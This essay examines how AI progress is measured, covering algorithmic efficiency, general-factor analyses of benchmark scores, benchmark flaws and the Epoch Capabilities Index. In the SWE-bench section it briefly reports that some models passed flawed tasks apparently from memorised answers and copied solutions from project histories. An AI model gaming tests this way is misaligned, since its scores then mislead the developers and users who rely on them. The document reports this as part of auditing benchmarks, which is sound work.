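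*Measurement of Technology Using Tradeoff Surfaces* (Martino, 1985) built on the distinction between moving along a surface, which is a design choice, and moving to a higher one, which is a technical advance. *Measuring Technological Change* (Alexander and Nelson, 1973) had taken a related approach to jet engines. It fitted an equation that combined characteristics such as thrust, weight, fuel consumption and turbine temperature into one number, the estimated date when an engine would pass its qualification test. Engines with the same estimated date form a surface, and an engine that passed earlier than estimated was ahead of its time.

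This is a compromise between one indicator and many. Forecasters must still choose the parameters in advance, and if buyers begin to care about something else, such as noise, a real improvement can look like stagnation. The shape of the surface also determines how much of one quality counts as equal to a given amount of another. A handful of parameters covers most of what a buyer wants to know about a jet engine, but the list could be very long for an AI system that writes code, translates and answers medical questions.

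### Algorithmic efficiency as an AI equivalent

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown tried to find a curve for AI that a wide range of decision makers could use. Better algorithms and more computing power can both raise accuracy, so they held performance fixed to separate the two. They fixed it at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks. AlexNet scored 79.1% on the ImageNet photographs, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the program's top five guesses.

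Hernandez and Brown multiplied the operations per training image by the number of passes through the images that a network needed to match AlexNet. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image over 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, used 0.39 billion over 4 passes, so it needed about 44 times fewer operations in total, (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4). Hernandez and Brown estimated that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Over the seven years between the two networks, Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives a factor of 11.

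The factor of 44 depends heavily on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Changing one training setting, the rate at which the network's adjustments shrink over time, often raised the measured efficiency of later networks two- to fourfold. The measure can also miss progress. A 2014 network called VGG was more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed more computation to reach AlexNet's level, so it counts as a decline in efficiency.

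Hernandez and Brown made the same calculation for other tasks.

| Task and fixed level of performance | Reduction in compute | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet level | 44 times | 7 years | 16 months |
| Images, ResNet-50 level (92.9%) | 10 times | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation, Seq2Seq level | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation, GNMT level | 9 times | 1 year | 4 months |
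| Go, AlphaGo Zero level | 8 times | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game), OpenAI Five level | 5 times | 2 months | 25 days |

They warn against comparing the two games with the rest, because each game's gains took place over a short period and came mostly from one research group. Dota 2's publisher also changed the rules about every two weeks during the original training, which increased the compute needed by an unknown amount. Even without the games, efficiency doubled about three to four times as fast in translation as in image recognition.

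### Effective compute

An earlier OpenAI analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years, the compute needed to reach AlexNet's level of performance fell 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two figures to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they called effective compute. By this measure, someone who only scaled up models using 2012 methods would have needed about 25 times as much compute to match the systems of 2018.

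Moore's law accounts for a factof only about 8 over six years, so nearly all of the 300,000-fold growth in AI training compute came from spending more money and running more chips in parallel. An analyst who tracked only Moore's law would have missed most of that growth. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that a model of progress that includes only compute or only algorithms is "kind of doomed", because the two multiply and neither is negligible.

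The multiplication is the weakest step, and Hernandez and Brown call it more speculative than the rest of their work. The factor of 25 comes from small image classifiers, and the 300,000 comes from very large systems that did other tasks. Hernandez and Brown think 25 is probably too low because it leaves out the gains that make a capability possible for the first time. For example, it excludes AlexNet's own gains because the comparison starts with AlexNet. Enlarging an older game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, though nobody tried it.

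Hernandez and Brown thought an algorithmic Moore's law was possible, and they had a precedent. Commercial software for a class of planning problems called mixed-integer programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware. But the head of a company that sold such software designed the benchmark, and the curve was smooth partly because it averaged 1,892 problems of varying difficulty.

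Hernandez and Brown argue that an AI equivalent of Moore's law would be harder to measure because it concerns a moving frontier of problems, not a single one. Transistors could be counted in 2020 as they were in 1970, but by the time researchers have several years of data on a task such as recognising photographs, the frontier has moved to something else. Heavy investment also tends to go to tasks where progress is easy, which biases the average upward. A slowdown might be easier to recognise. Hernandez and Brown suggested that if efficiency began to improve only twofold in five years, most people would understand that algorithmic progress had slowed.

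Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that nobody had yet tried to minimise the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which perhaps made it a more reliable measure. If an industry adopted the measure as a target, as chip makers adopted Moore's law, it could probably reduce that compute quickly without making anything more useful.

### Newer estimates

Later researchers moved from photographs to text. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Epoch AI's Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If the trend continued for five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 20 at the slow end of that range and about 4,000 at the fast end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 Epoch AI paper,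 used a score combining many benchmarks instead of text prediction. Its estimates of progress were higher but broadly consistent with earlier ones.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and could explain less than a factor of 10 this way. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below 100. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Efficiency therefore improved much faster for a laboratory training the largest models than for a university group training small ones. This weakens the case for multiplying a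 gain measured at one scale by growth in compute at another, as the 7.5 million figure does.

### When one curve is enough

One curve is enough when the number is almost the same as what people care about, as in chess, or when a known mechanism ties it to the other things they care about, as Dennard's rule tied transistor size to speed and power. The unit must also stay the same as the technology changes, and the number must be hard to raise with little effort. A long record helps with extrapolation but doesn't guarantee that the mechanism will last. Transistor counts didn't show in 2004 that clock speed was about to stall, and they kept rising afterwards. An analyst who also plotted clock speed could have seen the break within a few years, so even a very good indicator needs at least one other series as a check.

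Algorithmic efficiency is always measured in operations, but no known mechanism makes it improve at the same rate on different tasks. A forecaster in 2014 who assumed that translation would follow the AlexNet curve would have expected it to become about 5 times more efficient in three years, but Hernandez and Brown measured a 61-fold improvement.

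## Why progress in broadly capable systems may need many numbers

A chess program does one thing, so its rating describes it well. A language model writes code, translates, answers medical questions and reads charts, so describing it fully would require a list of its level at every task someone might give it. Progress in such systems is high-dimensional if no single number on the list determines the rest. A long list isn't enough to show this, because its entries might always move together.

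### Uneven levels and different users

Language models' scores rise at different rates on different benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted straight lines to models' scores by release date. Scores rose by about 9 points a year on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and by about 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

At any one date, models are also better at some tasks than others, and their strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three tests that psychologists use on humans. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for looking again where no token can be. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture and 0.99 when the same information also came as text.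 People did about equally well either way. In another test, which asks for the missing piece of a pattern, people got 81% right with pictures but only about 44% with a text version, while the models generally did better with text. The human samples were small (nine to eleven people, except for the 81%, which comes from an earlier study), but the contrast is large. What a person with a given score can do is therefore a poor guide to what a model with the same score can do.

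The case for many numbers depends on finding models that rank differently on different tasks. Uneven progress across benchmarks is not enough, because if MATH always rose by 34 points when MMLU rose by 9, anyone who knew one score could calculate the other.

Suppose model A scores 90 on one task and 40 on another, and model B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A leads with an average of 65 to B's 62.5. If the second task counts double, B leads with 63.3 to A's 56.7. They tie when the second task counts 1.2 times as much as the first. A translation agency and a software company could rank the models differently from the same four scores without either making a mistake. Any summary measure depends on a choice of weights, even if they are equal.

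A weighted average also lets strength at one task make up for weakness at another, but some jobs require both tasks. If the scores are success rates and failures on the two tasks are unrelated, A completes both 36% of the time and B 39%, so B is better for such a job even though A has the higher unweighted average. The choice of weights stops mattering only when one model is ahead on every task. For example, a model that scored 92 and 70 would be better than A and B for every user.

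### Cost, data and human help

Performance is only part of what a user cares about. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, list eight resources that AI systems consume: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human help, computation, network facilities and time. In the simplest case, a system's value to a user is

U = B(ψ) − [C₁(r₁) + … + C₈(r₈)]

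where ψ is its performance, B the benefit of that performance, and each C the cost to this user of the amount r of one resource. Any user with consistent preferences can therefore reduce all the dimensions to one number. The difficulty is that users have different numbers, because a large technology company and a small clinic do not put the same price on data or on an hour of an expert's time.

Human help is easy to overlook, since it can raise a system's measured performance while making the system less autonomous. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that the estimated probability of automating a task might change completely depending on whether the forecaster means automation at a reasonable cost or at any cost. Automation can also burden people other than those who adopt it. A company that replaces its call centre with voice recognition saves on wages, but its customers lose time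 and get frustrated.

The number of users matters too. Suppose one speech recogniser costs $1 million to build and $50 to adapt to each user, and a more general one costs $3 million and needs no adapting. The general system is cheaper once there are more than 40,000 users, but if both make the same number of errors, a chart of error rates would show no progress from one to the other.

When users disagree about the weights, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest asking whether a new system extends the Pareto surface, the set of systems that no other system beats on one dimension without losing on another. Forecasters drew similar trade-off surfaces for aircraft. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted systems from 22 papers on recognising handwritten digits by error rate and power consumption, and most were not on the surface. Those on it included some specialised chips designed for efficiency,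 which a ranking by accuracy alone would have undervalued.

### Tasks that are not yet on the list

Some tasks that will matter are not yet on anyone's list. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil 2025, Epoch AI) reproduces a table from a 2016 Harvard Business Review article in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng set out what AI could and could not do. Question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics were the capabilities that stood out by 2025, but none of them is in the table, so an indicator set built from it in 2016 would have tracked none of them.

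Erdil makes the same criticism of an economic forecast. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of US work exposed to language models (about 20% by wages) by the share of that work that would be worth automating (23%), then applied the likely cost savings. Erdil thinks this is reasonable if language models only get better at what they already do, but he expects future systems to do many things current ones cannot do at all.

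This argument supports revising the list, but does not by itself favour a long list over a short one. Twenty indicators of the tasks people had in mind in 2016 could have missed programming just as one could. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil would not rely on indicators of current performance at all, and prefers to reason from the computation and data a human brain needs. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that systems already do at some minimal level.

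### Scores that rise and fall together

The main objection to using many numbers is that together they contain much less information than their count suggests. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. So a model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at the others.

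Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. He proposed that one quantity, which he called g, underlies them. Statisticians call such a quantity a general factor, meaning one number that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

Principal component analysis is a common way to measure how much one number can capture. If ten benchmarks are each rescaled so that the variance of the models' scores, a measure of their spread, is 1, the total variance is 10. The first component is the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Each later component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components, and all ten together account for all the variance.

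Suppose every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7. The first component then gives each benchmark the same weight, and its variance is

1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3

which is 73% of the total. Each of the other nine components has a variance of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, or 3%. Real data can look much like this. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks with a related method and found a single factor with 75% of the variance.

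When the first component explains 73% of the variance, predictions from it still have larger errors than one might expect. The remaining 27% of each benchmark's variance leaves errors with a standard deviation √0.27, or 52%, as large as that of the original scores. If the models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the errors will have a standard deviation of about 10. Models also swap order between benchmarks quite often. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two models picked at random swap order between two benchmarks is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.7 this is about 25%, so about one pair of models in four is like A and B in the weighting example.

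### What the factor studies found

Researchers began applying these methods to language models in 2023 and disagreed on how many factors there are. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) summarises the early results. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor in 591 models on 12 benchmarks. That factor explained 85% of the variance according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, and about 66% according to Krakauer. Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced standard benchmarks to a few components, used these to predict results on other tasks, and found that the smaller components emphasised mathematics and programming.

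Later work covers newer models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kearns's 2026 Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studies 19 sets of language and reasoning puzzles known as BIG-Bench Hard. *AGC-Bench* (2026) looks for a general factor in creative tasks.

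| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% or 85% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 | 7 benchmarks | 78% |
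| Kearns | a large public leaderboard | 19 puzzle sets | 72% of the variance the tests share |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82% |

Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical share for human test batteries. The figures in the table are not strictly comparable, partly because the first component tends to explain a larger share of the variance when there are fewer tests. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, it explains 77.5% of the variance with four benchmarks, 73% with ten, and close to 70% with a hundred. That effect is only a few points, so most of the difference between 50% and 90% must come from the choice of models and tests, the treatment of missing scores, and the method. But every study found a large general factor, so doubts about one study would not explain the results of the others.

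The studies agree much less about the variation left after the general factor. Epoch AI's second component gives positive weights to tasks in which a model operates software by itself, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The author could not name this combination until a colleague identified it as Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The component is only borderline significant when compared with components from random data of the same shape.

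Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found Claude models at one end of their second factor and competition mathematics at the other. But agentic web search was on the same side as mathematics, which fits Epoch AI's description poorly. In Krakauer's smaller set, the second component separates basic arithmetic and code writing from harder mathematics and science questions. The second dimension changes so much from study to study that it probably reflects the particular models and tests as well as any lasting feature of AI.

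After the first component was removed, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, and the mean across all ten was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But when the first component weights five benchmarks almost equally, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative, because the arithmetic does not determine which of them stay positive. MATH and GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions) still had a correlation of 0.59, and basic arithmetic and code writing had one of 0.53.

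### Shared time and shared size

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose models span many years will tend to show higher correlations, because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are strongly correlated across ages five to fifteen, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank models released so far apart in the same order. Rankings from a benchmark that covers only a year's releases are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

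Krakauer tested how much this matters by removing the straight-line trend over time from each of the five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the mean correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. The shared trend therefore explains only part of the general factor. Among models of roughly the same date, those ahead of the trend on one benchmark still tended to be ahead on the others.

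Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in the next six months, and 64% after that. The last figure is based on only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways. The first component would therefore explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated, and usually well over a third by chance. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor, and when he pools all the models, the first component stays above 90% throughout. It is reasonable to hypothesise that the general factor is weakening as models specialise, but testing this requires many more recent models.

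Differences in model size, like differences in date, can raise the correlation between tests. In Kearns's data, the average rank correlation between puzzle sets was 0.64. Kearns fitted a curve for how scores on each set rise with a model's number of parameters, and after subtracting it, the average correlation fell to 0.48. By the formula above, two models with that correlation between tests change places on about a third of pairs of tests. The correlation is still clearly positive, so size does not explain everything the tests have in common.

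Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. When Kearns's own model took size into account, the single factor with 72% of the shared variance was replaced by three, with 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version without the size term produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Both versions transformed the scores in a way that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and this transformation seems to have split the factor. The number of dimensions a researcher finds can therefore depend on the units. Fogelson and colleagues found that whether the gap between cheap and frontier models closes can also depend on the units.

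### Benchmarks as a sample of tasks

A first component summarizes performance only on the tests that went into it, and those tests are not a random sample of what people might want from AI. Developers and academics write benchmarks for tasks that interest them and that a computer can mark. Most of the recorded scores in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection of 133 benchmarks are for mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge. Epoch AI also suspects a bias toward benchmarks on which the top models do badly, because those tend to attract attention.

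The mix of tests can hide a whole dimension. Suppose eight of ten benchmarks test mathematics and coding, with correlations of 0.9 between them. The other two test tact and reading scans, and correlate with nothing else. The first component's variance is 1 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.3, or 73% of the total, the same as when all ten had correlations of 0.7. Yet this component contains no information about tact or reading scans. If someone adds ninety more mathematics and coding tests of the same kind, the first component's share rises to about 88%, while the tact and scan tests fall to 1% each. For a hospital that wants a model to read scans, all the relevant information would be in the scan test's 1%.

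Analysts can partly guard against this by checking the weights and the smaller components, where the two odd tests would stand out, but this does not help with tasks that no benchmark covers. Factor analysis also misses any task that every model fails completely, because all the scores are zero and there is no variance to explain. Saturated tests have almost no variance either. Factor analysis therefore captures only what current models do with partial success, which excludes the tasks that concern Erdil most.

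Some direct evidence suggests abilities outside the usual general factor. *AGC-Bench* reports that its creativity factor remained after the analysis removed differences in fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The factor also remained when the analysis left out one domain or used random subsets of 60 models, so it does not depend on a few unusual systems. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on their picture puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. This second result is much weaker because it comes from ten models at most, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The average over all three of their psychological tests, however, had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

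### Predicting scores nobody has measured

The best argument for describing models with a few dimensions is that this successfully predicts their benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the possible entries were available, since no one runs every model on every test. Their method, BenchPress, replaces each percentage score s with log(s/(100 − s)), puts all benchmarks on a common scale, and predicts a missing entry by adding four terms: an overall level, a term for the model, a term for the benchmark, and a correction from two factors. It thus describes each model with three fitted numbers: the model's own term and its values on the two factors.

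With half of each model's scores hidden, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 percentage points. The predicted scores put two models in the right order on a benchmark 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when the true scores were at least five points apart. Errors were smallest when the predictions used two factors, rather than one or more than two.

A harder test resembles forecasting. For each of 27 models, it used only the scores of models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's own results chosen at random. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one known result, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the calculation counts the known results as predictions with no error. For a model with 25 published scores, revealing ten of them sets 40% of the errors to zero. The predictions are still accurate enough to show that a new model's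 results on a few tests are highly informative about its results on others.

AI capability may have more than two dimensions, even though two factors predict scores best. The models have 31 known scores on average, and with so little data, extra factors start to fit noise before they can capture smaller real differences. Kearns had complete scores for many more models, and a standard statistical test indicated five factors, or six after controlling for size. Half the prediction errors are also larger than the median of 4.6 points, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a few are very large. They do not recommend dropping benchmarks that their method predicts well, because running a test can show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data.

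How much this matters depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know how fast models are improving at the kinds of things people already test can get most of the answer from a general factor. The shared trend over time doesn't distort that answer, because it is what the forecaster wants to measure. A laboratory deciding whether to spend thousands of dollars on another evaluation can also learn something from a prediction that is accurate to within five points. But a buyer choosing between two frontier models that are three points apart needs the actual scores. A regulator who asks whether a model can help design a pathogen needs a test of that ability, because the prediction error for it could be large even if the median error across 133 benchmarks is small.

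### Abilities chosen in advance

Factor analysis derives dimensions from the scores, so the dimensions can change with every new set of models. Some researchers prefer to choose the abilities first. Krakauer describes a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which places a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

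A profile that scores each ability against the adult level can reveal an ability that all models lack. Suppose a definition covers ten abilities and a model has reached the adult level on nine but cannot form long-term memories. An equal average gives it 90%, which makes it look almost finished. The profile shows a zero for long-term memory, a gap that could rule the model out for any job that takes more than a day to learn. It would show that zero even if every other model had the same gap.

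Zhou and colleagues rate how much of each ability a question demands, then estimate how high those demands can go before a model starts to fail. An ordinary percentage score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, so removing a few hard ones raises it. The estimated demand levels should stay about the same when the mix changes, which would make it easier to continue a series after a test becomes saturated.

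Both approaches avoid having to extract dimensions, but someone must then choose them. The choice usually draws on human psychology, and models' abilities may not divide up in the same way. Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether the versions of their tests that people found hardest were also the hardest for models. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched people's pattern of difficulty about as closely as people matched one another's. For the other eight, the relationship was close to zero or negative.

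### Why the scores move together

Whether a general factor will keep predicting performance on new tasks depends on what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce about the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, and scores rise together only because customers want models that do everything and developers fund all of that work.

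The difference matters for tasks nobody has tested. In a deep world, a rise in the general factor is evidence that models will also be better at those tasks. In a contingent world, it is evidence only about tasks developers have worked on, and the correlations could weaken as soon as money becomes scarce and developers have to specialise.

Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that models carry out by themselves, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for this view, though such training might improve performance well beyond the tasks it covers. The direct test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for, and scores that followed the general factor would support the deep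 view. This test is hard to run because outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for them. Until someone runs it, a forecaster who relies on a general factor has reason to also watch what kinds of training data developers are buying.

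## How many benchmarks are merged into one score

Researchers merge benchmarks because a single one rarely lasts long enough to show a long-run trend. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The correction explains little of the rise. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of the original Tier 4 at 40%, so a model could score at most 60%, and adjusting for that limit raises the initial 5% only to about 8%.

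Every benchmark covers a limited range of ability, and widening that range without adding questions makes the benchmark less precise at each level. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the score responds strongly to small differences in ability near that level, but weaker models all score close to zero and stronger ones close to 100%. If the designers spread the questions over ten levels of difficulty, the test covers a wider range but has only 100 questions at each level. For a model that gets half the questions at some level right, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 questions.

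### Faulty tasks and test harnesses

Scores can also stall or rise for reasons unrelated to ability. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model is given the code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. The fix is accepted if it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after experts screened 1,699 candidate problems. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible.

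OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model at 81% could gain only about 3 more points.

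Some models solved flawed problems anyway, probably because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not, and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

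OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

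These flaws can lower or raise scores, since strict tests reject correct fixes and weak tests accept incomplete ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passed 80.3%, then at least 10% of the tasks were both broken and passed. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI has a stake in its audits because it competes on these benchmarks, but it also gave up a test on which its own models scored well.

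A score also depends on the test harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, keeps track of past events and carries out the model's actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported on the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long history. The standard harness is better for comparing models because every developer's model gets the same software, but the higher score is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools could achieve. Someone who took one score from each harness could mistake the 37-point difference for progress.

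Smaller technical details also matter. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, found and fixed several problems in the testing software during its first large runs. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware because hardware may affect the results.

### How the ECI is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to measure a longer trend than any single benchmark can, and to reduce the effect of one bad test. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind paid for and co-wrote. They assume that one number describes each model, that two numbers describe each benchmark, and that together these three determine the score:

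score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope α_b describes how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. At a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above it scores 95%. At a slope of 3, a model one unit above scores 95%, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

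The formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recommends the same approach for AI, because average accuracy on a dataset does not show why a model succeeds or whether its ability extends beyond the test. Psychologists usually apply the formula to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because many developers publish only the average score. This lets them include many more benchmarks but gives them less information about each.

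A model tested on two benchmarks links their scales. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* has a table of scores on three mathematics tests, which are GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and the lower tiers of FrontierMath. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS, which shows that OTIS is much harder. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS and 27% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is harder still. No model in the table has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so among these three tests only OTIS connects the 2023 models with the 2025 models, although the full index has other links.

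Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It uses no release dates or training compute figures, so it does not assume the steady rise over time that the results show.

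The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged. Doubling capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes gives the same predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

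For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The 0.84 units between them become 20 points, so one original unit is about 24 points. This conversion puts GPT-4 at about 125, close to the 126 that Epoch publishes. The scores have no absolute meaning, so a model with 150 points is not 15% better than one with 130.

Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method. Its *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate. The fit also accounts for scores varying less near the ends of the scale. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from the prediction by 10 points when the prediction is 50%, the formula implies a typical difference of about 4 points when it is 95%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because Epoch fixes their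 values, so the range for any other model describes its position relative to those two.

Before fitting, Epoch corrects for guessing and for known errors. On a test with four answer choices per question, guessing scores 25% on average, so Epoch counts 25% as zero. It also uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings, such as how long the model may think. The index therefore reflects each model's best performance, which may be better than what a user gets at an affordable setting.

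### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues' formula explains, on average, 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures are in line with the factor studies. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

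New benchmarks are also less informative. If nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the fit shows that it is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. This makes it harder to tell how far the best models are from solving them.

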